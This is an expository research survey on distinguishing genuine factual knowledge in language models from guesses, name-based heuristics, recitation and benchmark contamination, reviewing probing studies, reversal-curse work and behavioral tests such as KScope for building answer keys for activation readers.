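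Low popularity doesn't show that a fact is missing either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used ten questions per fact to test separately whether a model had encoded the fact and whether it could recall it. In the strongest models, encoding differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, but recall often differed by more than 25. Dropping obscure subjects from a key may therefore discard facts that an activation reader could have found. Using a different name for the same subject also often changed the answers of 13 models in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026).

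### When the cue is what the model represents

A model that infers an answer from a person's name has to represent something about that name. At the last token of "Jean Marais", the activation might encode "a French name" or "speaks French". The second is hard to classify because it connects a subject to a relation and an object, as a represented fact does, but the model inferred it from the spelling and would infer the same about a Jean who spoke only English.

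Whether such an inference belongs in the answer key depends on what the reader is for. If a researcher wants to know what a model assumes about a user, the reader should report a nationality inferred from the user's name. But if the researcher wants to know what the model learned about Marais, the inference shouldn't count as knowledge of him.

A reader that reports only "a Swedish-sounding name" is right about the activation in either case. A strict grader marks this report wrong if the reference answer is "born in Sweden", but a lenient one may accept it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 correct answers came from names and the other 700 from known facts, and a reader accurately reports 80% of each. The strict grader credits only the 560 facts, which leaves an apparent gap of 44%. The lenient grader also credits the 240 name cues, which reduces the gap to 20%. But the lenient grader could also give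 a high score to a reader that described every name and reported no facts.

The other two heuristics make it easier for a reader to match the answer key without finding a fact. If the answer is part of the subject's name, a reader that recovers "Fiat Multipla" from the activations has already recovered "Fiat". If the prompt favors one answer, an activation oracle asked the same question may favor it too, even if the activations contain nothing about the subject. A text-only baseline would show how many of these matches the reader could have made without activations.

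## Answers reproduced from memorized text

A model can answer "Sweden" to a prompt about Lindgren because the prompt is the beginning of a sentence it memorized in training. The wording of the prompt then leads to the answer, and the model may use little information about Lindgren.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as reproducing a previously seen token sequence almost exactly, in a way that usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. It also warns against treating every correct recall as memorization. A model that does represent Lindgren's birthplace also learned it from training text.

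A model can answer a question correctly by continuing a sentence it memorized. If it memorized a test item instead, it may have learned only the letter of the answer. For example, if the training text contained an exam question followed by "Answer: B", the model can write "B" without representing what option B says about the subject. A model that has linked the fact to the subject should still answer correctly when the question is reworded or the options are reordered.

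### Biographies of invented people

These cases are hard to tell apart in an ordinary model, because its training text may contain both the source of a fact and the exact question the researcher asks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on their biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences, which gave the attributes in that order. Anya Briar Forger's biography began with her birth date, October 2, 1996, and later named Meta Platforms as her employer.

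The main model had 124 million parameters. After training, it predicted the tokens of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, given the biography up to that point. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" for half of the people and tested it on the other half. Its training data included the second group's biographies but no questions about them.

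The model answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which come right after the name in the biographies. It got 33% of birth dates right and averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. A model with 682 million parameters also failed with every fine-tuning setting the researchers tried.

Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Training text for each person | Accuracy on new questions |
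|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five reworded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five reworded biographies, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

All five models could complete the biographies they were trained on almost perfectly. A researcher who tested them by sentence completion would have labeled nearly every fact as known, including the 90% that the first model could not give when asked.

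Whether a model can answer questions about a person also depends on the rest of its training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, a model trained on one fixed-order biography per person answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly. In another experiment, they added five reworded and shuffled biographies for each of 100,000 more people. This raised accuracy on the people with a single shuffled biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding text from Wikipedia and books did not help in the same way.

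Web text usually describes famous people in many ways, so a large model has probably connected many facts about them to their names. It is less likely to have done this for a fact that appears in only one fixed form, but the experiment with 100,000 extra people shows that a model can still make the connection if it reads enough varied text of the same kind.

### What the probes found at the name

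Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find where in a biography each attribute becomes readable from the model's activations. They trained the probes on final-layer activations at the tokens just before each attribute. The table shows how often a probe correctly predicted the first token of the employer's name. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 1.5% of the time.

| Token the probe reads | One biography | Two reworded biographies, same order |
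|---|---|---|
| Just before the birth city | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Just before the university | 1.3% | 8.4% |
| Just before the major | 2.4% | 34.6% |
| Just before the employer | 99.5% | 99.3% |

When a model was trained on one biography per person, a probe of its activations could not identify a person's employer until the model was about to write it. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe identified the employer 99.9% of the time before the model had read any of the six attributes.

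The researchers also gave the models only a person's name and trained a probe to predict the person's employer from the activation at the next token. Across the different kinds of training text, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. When the probe could not predict the employer, fine-tuning could not teach the model to answer questions about it.

Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that when every biography has the same order, the model can predict the employer from the birthday, city and university that precede it, roughly as if it had learned that whoever was born on that day and attended that university worked at Meta. Shuffling the sentences makes these clues unreliable, so the name is the only clue that is always available.

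A linear probe on the final layer could miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. But the model's failures on the questions support the same conclusion, so this is the clearest example of a model reproducing a fact correctly without connecting it to its subject.

### Asking for the fact in reverse

A model that can answer reworded questions about a fact may still fail when the question reverses the fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but the name and the description always came in the same order. Given the description, the model named the person 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the latter case, it gave the correct name no higher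 probability than a random one. Models could make the inference when the original statement was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers suspected that training text seldom mentions the parent first.

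Small models given ordinary training on facts stated in one direction still fail to answer questions that reverse them. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported near-zero success on such questions for a 1-billion-parameter model, and 50% after a change to the training data. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) also reported close to zero for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A version trained to restore hidden parts of each sentence reached 45% on questions about invented celebrities.

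The gap between direct and reverse questions is much smaller for the largest models on real facts, perhaps partly because their training text states many facts in both directions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had encoded. Letting the model reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, which the researchers take as evidence that the models have the link in both directions but cannot always recall it. The models may have answered some of the multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options.

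A model's failure to answer the reversed question is poor evidence that it was reciting. The activation at "Lindgren" can encode her birthplace even if the model never produces "Lindgren" when prompted with "Sweden". Many facts also have no sensible reverse question. For example, "Who was born in Sweden?" has millions of correct answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) similarly warns that swapping the two names does not always produce a valid test.

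Even if a model answers correctly in both directions, that doesn't show it has a single fact that works both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared internal states in models that passed the reversal test and found that the states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored them separately. They averaged over only 20 facts, and their probe could detect only linear relationships. A researcher who wants to read birthplaces from people's names should therefore test the model in that direction.

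### Looking for leaked test questions

When a model's developer publishes the training text, a researcher can search it for the test questions. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Of the 346 problems long enough for the search, 183 had a 15-word stretch from the middle of the problem that also appeared in the training data.

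For closed models, researchers search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions because search results contained the correct answer and enough of the question's wording. Balepur and colleagues' toolkit flags a question only if the item itself appears online, not if a page merely contains the relevant knowledge. This distinction matters for an answer key because a model should learn Lindgren's birthplace from a page about her life.

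A search of the training data can miss leaked test items, and finding one does not show that the model used it. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that paraphrased copies escape searches for matching word sequences but still raise scores. It also distinguishes storing a test item from using it to answer, because a model can store an item without using it.

Researchers can also test for memorization by giving the model the first part of a question and checking whether it writes the rest. Anand cites Wu and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them word for word. It completed almost none of the problems written after its training.

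The results of this test depend heavily on how much text is left to complete. Anand gave seven models problems from two mathematics contests, held in 2025 and 2026, which he treated as unseen by the models. Given 60% of each problem, no model completed one exactly. Given 80%, they completed 8.6%, often because the only words left were a stock request such as "Find m+n". On MATH-500, a looser test based on overlapping words flagged 22.6% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figure fell to 11.4% when Anand counted only problems that models from other families could not complete similarly well. For Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, the same restriction lowered the figure from 8.0% to 1.6%.

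Three leading models showed little sign of having memorized the exam questions in *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with images, when given 35% of each question. But this is weak evidence that the models had not seen the questions before. Anand found almost no distinctive recall in two models that another developer had fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Math family, even though one of their base models had completed more than half of MATH-500. The fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the questions but not the benefit of having seen them.

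Guessable text can make leakage look far more common than it is. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong option or one word of the question and asked six models to fill it in. They counted 72.5% of questions as memorized. Their word test is valid only if a model that hasn't memorized the question would almost never find the missing word, but people regularly fill such gaps from context. The models reproduced the hidden wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is probably better evidence of memorization, though some wrong options are also easy to guess.

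### Reworded questions

If a model is reciting memorized text, rewording a question should lower its accuracy. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. They measured how much more accurate each model was on the original questions than on reworded ones, then subtracted the same difference for a Llama 2 model without the extra training. The adjusted difference averaged 18.7 percentage points for the models trained on test questions, compared with −1.2 points for two models trained only on legitimate practice questions.

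The subtraction was necessary because rewording can make a question harder. On HellaSwag, models that had not trained on the leaked questions lost about 21 points, as much as some that had. The method also missed models that had trained on the reworded questions. Their average difference was −9.1 points. These models could be detected with newly written questions, on which their accuracy was much lower than on the reworded ones.

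Among 47 public models, differences in contamination were small. The median was zero and 95% of cases were below 3.5 points, although Qwen1.5-110B-Chat reached 16.4 points on school mathematics problems. These figures would not show leakage that affected all the models equally, so they are better evidence that the ranking of models is sound than that any one model's correct answers were not memorized.

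Reddy M and Karmakar found that rewording about 100 MMLU questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. Describing the subject indirectly instead of naming it lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. Results varied widely by model. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points from rewording, but GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, gained 8.9. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, so its results may reflect a problem with the test. An indirect description also requires the model to first work out who or what the question is about.

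*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often answer a paraphrase correctly after failing the original, which memorization of the original cannot explain. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After rewording, it gets 12 of those 70 wrong and 7 of the other 30 right, so its accuracy falls by 5 points. If ordinary sensitivity to wording makes as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, it accounts for about 7 of the 12 new errors. Removing all 12 from an answer key would therefore discard more facts that the model may represent than answers it recited.

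*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with natural rephrasings of them, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons across 13 models. This suggests that recent models seldom depend on the exact words of the source for reasonably prominent facts. However, the comparisons used overall distributions, so gains on some facts could have offset losses on others.

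### Altered questions and reordered options

Changing a question's meaning reveals recitation more distinctively than changing only its wording. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old answer after a small edit makes it wrong. A researcher could change a number in a mathematics problem, or replace Anya Briar Forger's name with another person's in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and leave the other details alone. If the model still wrote "Meta Platforms" after the name changed, it would be drawing the answer from the surrounding text. A different wrong answer is less informative, because the new numbers may be harder to work with or the new name less familiar.

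Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question tests whether the model memorized the answer's letter. If it learned only that the answer is B, it should fail when the correct option moves to D. A model that memorized the correct option's text can still pass, and replacing that option with "none of the others" would detect this only imperfectly.

Recent results differ greatly on how much shuffling the answer options changes accuracy. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed average accuracy by less than 1 point for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B on six clinical datasets. Accuracy varied by at most 1.3 points on the video questions in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026). But *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini lost between 27 and 45 points on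 medical tests. After shuffling, the model chose the same content only slightly more often than chance. The paper attributes this to sensitivity to position, though a mistake in matching the new letters to the options could produce the same pattern.

An unfamiliar format can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* numbered the options instead of lettering them, a model still answered 376 of 454 questions with a letter. The researchers gave credit when the letter corresponded to the correct option's position. A stricter grader would have marked all 376 answers wrong and recorded a large drop in the score.

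### What an activation reader should find

Suppose a researcher builds an answer key from the biographies that the single-biography model completes correctly, then gives a reader the activation at each person's name. A faithful reader should report the name and perhaps that a biography is starting, but not the employer, because the probes found no sign of the employer until much later. The key would count almost all of these reports as misses. If the researcher instead used the token just before the employer, the reader could match nearly the whole key by detecting the model's next word.

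The employer becomes readable only late in the biography, which helps distinguish recitation from knowledge. The name at the start already identifies the text the model will reproduce, but the employer can't be read there. If a reader finds an answer at the subject's name, several sentences before the model writes it, and a text-only baseline doesn't, this kind of simple recitation is unlikely to be the explanation. The test is much weaker for a short prompt like "Astrid Lindgren was born in", where only a few tokens separate the name from the answer. Even in the single-biography model, a probe could perfectly predict the birth month just before the date, which comes soon after the name.

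If a model has memorized a test item, the answer might appear as soon as the model has read enough of the question to recognize it. The question alone doesn't determine which letter is correct, so if a reader found the right letter before the options appeared, more often than the model's letter preferences would explain, this would be strong evidence that the item had leaked. After the options appear, the reader could output both "B" and the text of option B even if the model hasn't linked that text to the subject, because both are in the prompt.

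An oracle can complicate the result if it is a copy of the target model and memorized the same text. It might recover Anya Briar Forger's name from the activation and then recite her biography until it reaches her employer. A researcher could estimate $f$ for recited answers by training a target model on one biography per person, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, making an oracle from it, and counting how often the oracle names the employer from the activation at the person's name.

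## Behavioral tests for whether a correct answer rests on knowledge

A model can answer correctly by guessing, following a cue or reciting a sentence, so researchers have to ask further questions to test whether the answer rests on knowledge. Choosing those questions requires an idea of what knowledge involves beyond being right, which philosophers have debated since Plato. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from that debate and worked out what each would mean for a language model.

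### What the definitions would have researchers measure

| Definition | What a model needs besides a true answer | Are lucky guesses excluded? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief (Sartwell) | Confidence in the fact and everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | Yes, because a guess is not a belief | Confidence in the fact and in related statements |
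| Justified true belief (Nozick) | Confidence and a justification | Yes, because a guess has no justification | Reasoning or training text that supports the answer |
| Knowledge as a basic concept (Williamson) | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | No, if the bank is whatever the model outputs | A distinct store of facts, which nobody had identified |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Confidence that results only from aiming at the truth | Yes, because a guess is right by accident | What caused the answer |
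| Useful belief (Austin) | Confidence that leads to other correct and relevant predictions | Usually, because the other predictions tend to fail | Answers to relevant related questions |

Confidence here means that the model strongly favors one answer over the alternatives. Requiring it excludes a model that is split between Sweden and Norway, but not one that confidently answers "Sweden" because of the name Lindgren. The justification requirement may not exclude an answer based on the name either, because most people with Swedish-sounding names probably were born in Sweden, which makes the name a fairly good reason for the answer.

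Only the virtue definition clearly concerns what caused the answer. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. It is also the hardest definition to test from outputs alone, and they call how to do so an open question. The closest behavioral test they cite is a filter by Biran and colleagues, who discarded facts that a model could still predict when critical parts of the input were missing.

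Much of the research on what models know uses a weaker standard than any of these except Williamson's. Researchers count a fact as known if the model fills in one blank correctly. Each test below strengthens that standard by ruling out some of the ways the model could have been right without knowing the fact.

### Agreement across paraphrases

The researcher writes several versions of a question, keeping the subject and relation the same, then asks the model each version in a new conversation and checks whether the answer stays the same. If the model is guessing each time, its answers will soon differ. They may also differ if the model was continuing a memorized sentence.

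A model can pass a consistency test by using a heuristic. "Astrid Lindgren" appears in every paraphrase of the question, so a model that relies on the sound of the name will answer "Sweden" every time. It may even be more consistent than a model that represents the fact but recalls it unreliably.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, of which 700 rest on represented facts, 200 are inferred from names and 100 are fresh guesses. If 85% of the first group, 95% of the second and 2% of the third pass a behavioral test, the researcher keeps 595, 190 and 2 answers from the three groups. The share of answers that don't rest on represented facts falls from 30% to 24%. Almost all of these are inferred from names, and the share of name-based answers rises from 20% to 24%.

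Consistency across paraphrases is too common to be strong evidence of knowledge by itself. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of about 70% to 85% of benchmark questions, and two to four different answers to the rest.

Researchers can test for memorization by comparing a model's performance on sentences from its training data and on unseen sentences. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared how consistent models' predictions were across paraphrases in each group, on the assumption that recitation would produce a difference. It found none and took this as evidence against memorization. But the average correlation between predictions for a sentence and its paraphrases was below 0.2 for all but one model. With so little consistency in either group, a difference would have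 been hard to detect.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model may have the fact but cannot express it consistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* counts a correct answer to even one paraphrase as strong evidence of knowledge, provided the model answers in its own words. A model asked for the capital of France could name thousands of cities, so it is unlikely to get Paris by guessing.

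The argument is good for Paris but much weaker for Lindgren, because a model that recognizes a Nordic name has only about five countries to choose from. Extra attempts weaken it further. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using relations the researchers considered hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. The models answered 21% of questions correctly when they took the most probable token at each step, but at least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44% of questions. The researchers suggest that some of the extra correct answers may be guesses.

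### Agreement across question formats

A researcher can also test the same fact with an open question, an unfinished sentence, a multiple-choice question and a set of true/false statements. If the model answers correctly only when it is given options, it may have eliminated the wrong ones or found a cue in them. A model that has memorized only that the answer is "B" can't answer without the options.

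True/false questions need particular care because a model may accept almost any plausible answer. *Inside-Out* gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model was shown each possible answer separately, and its probability of calling the answer true was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses", which is correct, and "BMW Group". Checking only the correct answer would have shown high confidence but missed that the model was just as confident in a wrong one.

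To avoid this, the researcher can also present wrong answers. *Inside-Out* scores knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the model rates the correct answer higher. The Volvo question had two correct and four incorrect candidates, making eight pairs. In the true/false ratings, the model rated the correct answer higher in five of them, for a score of 0.625. This describes the model's uncertainty far better than the 0.98.

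Getting the same answer across formats does not rule out a heuristic that uses the subject's name, since every format includes the name. Different answers are also hard to interpret, because a model may recognize a fact it cannot produce or may mishandle an unfamiliar format.

### Consistency with what the fact implies

If a model knows a fact, it should also get right what follows from that fact. Fierro and colleagues illustrate this test with Llama 3 8B and the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model's outputs affirmed the statement and correctly added that platypuses have fur. But they also affirmed that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model fails the definition of knowledge based on coherent belief. It passes the one based on useful belief, because its claim that mammals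 don't lay eggs is right most of the time, and the one based on justification, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals.

Failing the model for this seems too harsh. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalization. A contradiction between two answers shows that at least one is wrong as literally stated, but that may not be the answer under test.

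The choice of implications matters even more. A model that guessed Lindgren was born in Sweden can infer from that guess that she was born in Europe, in a country whose capital is Stockholm. Questions about these implications test what the model knows about Sweden, so it will pass whether it recalled her birthplace, inferred it from her name or guessed.

If a model correctly says that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, a more informative test is to ask for a fact that implies this answer but doesn't follow from it, such as her town of birth. She was born in Vimmerby, a small town in southern Sweden, which the model could hardly have guessed from her name or from the word "Sweden". The question must come in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model could choose a town to fit the country it had already given. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the original knowledge,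 since it can know someone's country of birth without knowing the town.

### Stability under contrary suggestions

In this test, the researcher adds a false statement to the prompt that Lindgren was born in Denmark, then asks again. The idea is that a model should abandon a guess more easily than a fact it knows. This has some support from several studies, cited in *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which models tended to follow the text in the prompt when they were uncertain.

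However, a model can be led to give a wrong answer about something it knows. *Inside-Out* cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who biased a model toward wrong answers about known facts by changing the structure of its input, and the model could write plausible justifications for those answers. A model trained to agree with users may change its answer whenever a user disagrees.

A model can also keep a correct answer after a contrary suggestion without knowing the fact. If it infers "Sweden" from Lindgren's name, it can still do so after a researcher suggests Denmark. The researcher could test for this by making the same suggestion about invented people with Swedish-sounding names. If the model keeps "Sweden" as often for them as for Lindgren, keeping it for Lindgren adds no evidence that the model knows where she was born.

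### KScope

KScope combines paraphrases, repeated sampling and statistical tests. Xiao and colleagues write 20 paraphrases of each question and collect 100 responses from the model at a temperature of 1, letting it reason before each answer. They then find which answers are tied for most common, after allowing for chance variation, and assign one of five statuses:

| Status | Answers tied for most common | Do they include the correct one? |
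|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | One | Yes |
| Conflicting correct | More than one, but not all | Yes |
| Absent | All | Yes, but so is every other answer |
| Conflicting wrong | More than one, but not all | No |
| Consistent wrong | One | No |

A single measure of uncertainty would miss some of these differences. For example, entropy is about 1.37 bits both when a model divides its responses among three answers 45%, 45% and 10%, and when it divides them 60%, 20% and 20%, although only the second distribution has a single most common answer.

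Four tests lead to a status. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" 50 times, "Norway" 30 times and "Denmark" 20 times.

1. A binomial test checks whether the model usually refuses or gives an invalid response. If significantly more than half the responses are invalid, the knowledge is absent. Here none are.
2. A multinomial test checks whether the responses differ from an even split among the options. If they don't, the knowledge is absent. Here they do, with a *p*-value of about 0.001.
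3. Likelihood ratio tests compare the even split with distributions in which two options are tied above the third. The best fit has Sweden and Norway tied at 40% and Denmark at 20%, which is significantly better than the even split, so Denmark drops out. With more than three options, the researchers repeat this step.
4. Another binomial test checks whether one of the two remaining options is more common than the other. Fifty against 30 is significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.02.

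KScope therefore classifies the model's status as "consistent correct", although the model was wrong half the time. Consistency in KScope means that the model gives one answer more often than any other, which is a much weaker condition than giving the same answer to every paraphrase. A researcher building an answer key would probably also want to require a minimum share of correct responses.

Xiao and colleagues applied the procedure to nine models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used two medical and two general datasets of three-option questions. GPT-4o wrote the two wrong options for the general questions. For most models, consistent correct was the most common result. Models also favored a single answer, right or wrong, more often than they favored several. When they favored several, the correct answer was usually among them.

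Larger models in each family had more consistent correct answers, and all the models had fewer on the medical questions. Adding a passage with evidence for the correct answer increased the share of consistent correct answers for every model and dataset. It sometimes also increased the share of absent knowledge, as with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical research questions. Carefully shortening the passages and labeling their sources raised the rate of successful updates by another 4.3% on average. Without the source labels, the shortened passages helped in every status except consistent wrong, so a model's consistent wrong answers may be hard to change.

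KScope is good at detecting guesses. A model that guesses among all the options each time should be classified as absent, and one that excludes Denmark and guesses between the other two should be classified as conflicting correct. But a model that excludes both wrong options, or infers "Sweden" from the name, will be classified as consistent correct. Letting the model reason before each answer gives it more opportunity to exclude options or make that inference.

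The tests also treat the 100 responses as independent, which they may not be. If the model guesses at random independently each time, no more than about 5% of questions should get past the second test. But if it picks a random option for each paraphrase and repeats it in all five responses to that paraphrase, it makes only 20 guesses, and about 44% of questions would receive a status other than absent. Some of them would be classified as consistent correct.

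### Graded knowledge categories

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, needed to know which facts a Google model, PaLM 2-S, already had before they trained it on others. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the answer at temperature zero and 16 more at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. These gave four categories:

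| Category | Answers at temperature zero | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% | 98% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | 68% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | 14% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | 2% |

The last column comes from a model fine-tuned on a natural mixture of the four categories, with training stopped at its best point, and tested on questions it had not trained on. These results show that the categories predict later performance well, but they are weaker evidence that the categories measure knowledge, because a model that infers countries from names before fine-tuning will probably still do so afterward. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows.

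The procedure varied the worked examples but not the wording of the question, so it would not detect a model that depends on that wording. The examples also all used the same relation as the question. Four answered questions about where places are located show the model what kind of answer to give and may make a guess more likely to be correct.

The weakly known category is the most likely to contain guesses. One of its questions asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The model's answers at temperature zero included "film director" and "actor", and its samples included "musician" and the correct answer, "journalist". If a model with no information about McGrew produced "journalist" 2% of the time, it would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 160 samples.

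KScope gives wrong answers more weight than Gekhman and colleagues do. Asked for the capital of the Toledo District in Belize, PaLM 2-S sometimes gave the right town, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital. Gekhman and colleagues count the fact as "maybe known". If most of the answers were "Belmopan", KScope would label it "consistent wrong". The "maybe known" label suits a researcher checking for any trace of the fact, while "consistent wrong" suits one who wants to know what the model would normally say.

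The highly known category includes facts that a model gets right through a reliable heuristic, though it still seems the safest reference for what the model knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses it this way, measuring forgetting on a set of highly known facts.

### Two hidden worlds

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, August 2026) used a design that shows which correct answers were lucky, something researchers have to infer in ordinary tests. Each prompt contained a table of five candidates, with one relevant value missing, and asked whether exactly one candidate qualified. The model could request the missing value with a single tool call, and Bronder instructed the model not to assume anything about it.

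Every prompt omitted a value and was consistent with two cases. In one, the missing value made the model's candidate the only one that qualified, and in the other it did not. The text was the same in both cases, so if the model named a candidate without checking, its answer was right in one case and wrong in the other, but unsupported in both. A program could detect unsupported answers without the answer key by trying each possible value and seeing whether the correct answer changed.

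In one experiment, Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in 21 of 64 cases. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. It answered 54 of the 64 cases correctly, so about 20% of its correct answers were lucky. With two equally likely worlds, the know-or-guess model would estimate one lucky answer for each wrong one, or ten in total, which is close to the eleven Bronder counted.

A later experiment, with 512 responses, produced 33 unsupported answers. Bronder went back to the point where the model gave each answer and supplied either the missing value or a reply of the same length with no information. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the value contradicted them, and none after the uninformative reply. Asking a model to look again may therefore do little to expose an unsupported answer.

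The tasks were artificial, and the failure depended on the model. Gemma 4 requested the missing value in all 512 of its responses. The design also requires the researcher to know all the information the model can use, which is possible for a table in a prompt but not for facts learned from ordinary training text.

Questions about an invented person can show that a correct answer need not rest on knowledge. Suppose a model has read an invented person's biography that omits their birthplace, and a researcher writes two answer keys, one saying Sweden and the other Norway. If the model answers "Sweden", it is right only under the first key, although its activations are the same in both cases. Now suppose an evaluation of a tool that reads those activations keeps only the questions the model answers correctly. Under the first key, the tool would be marked as missing a known fact if it accurately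 reported no birthplace. Under the second, the question would be excluded.

### One fact through the whole battery

Suppose a model answers "Sweden" when a researcher asks in which country Astrid Lindgren was born.

The researcher collects 100 responses to 20 paraphrases of the question, and 97 of the responses are "Sweden". A model that guessed anew each time among the Nordic countries would almost never produce this result, and a single memorized sentence is unlikely to fit all 20 wordings. But the model could still be inferring "Sweden" from the name alone.

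In ten more paraphrases, the researcher replaces the name with "the author of *Pippi Longstocking*". The model still outputs "Sweden". The prompt no longer contains the name, but the model may have retrieved it from the description and then inferred the country from its sound. It may also associate the book with Sweden without representing anything about the author's birth.

The next test varies the question format. The model picks Sweden from shuffled lists that also contain Norway, Denmark and Finland, and it rejects the other three when asked about each separately. These results show that it distinguishes Sweden from close alternatives. Elimination was never a good explanation for its first answer, because it gave that answer without a list of options.

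In a new conversation, the researcher asks for the town, and the model outputs "Vimmerby". This is the most informative result so far, because neither the name nor the country suggests such a small place. The researcher would have learned little from "Stockholm", because the model could have given the country's largest city if it represented only the country, or even if it had guessed the country too.

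Finally, the researcher claims that Lindgren was born in Denmark, and the model's reply contradicts this. When the researcher makes the same claim about ten invented authors with Swedish-sounding names, the model's replies agree with it for eight of them. The model's answer about Lindgren is evidently based on more than the sound of her name.

This model very probably knows the fact. Most of the evidence came from the town and the comparison with invented authors, while 100 responses to paraphrases excluded little besides guessing and recitation. The table shows what each test can be expected to catch:

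| Route to the answer | Paraphrases | Formats | Implications | Contrary suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh guess | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it, in separate conversations | Probably catch it |
| Same guess every time | Miss it unless the wording affects it | Catch a preferred letter or position | Catch it only with facts that the guess doesn't imply | Uncertain |
| Heuristic based on the name | Miss it unless they remove the name | Miss it | Catch it only with facts that the name doesn't suggest | Miss it without invented subjects for comparison |
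| Prompt that favors one answer | Catch it if the new wording favors another | Sometimes catch it | Sometimes catch it | Uncertain |
| Elimination | Miss it if the options stay the same | Catch it when the options are removed | Sometimes catch it | Uncertain |
| Memorized sentence | Usually catch it | Usually catch it | Catch it unless the sentence includes the related fact | Uncertain |
| Memorized answer letter | May miss it | Catch it | Catch it | Uncertain |

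Passing every behavioral test shows only that a model can produce the fact. The activations that the reader receives may still not contain it.

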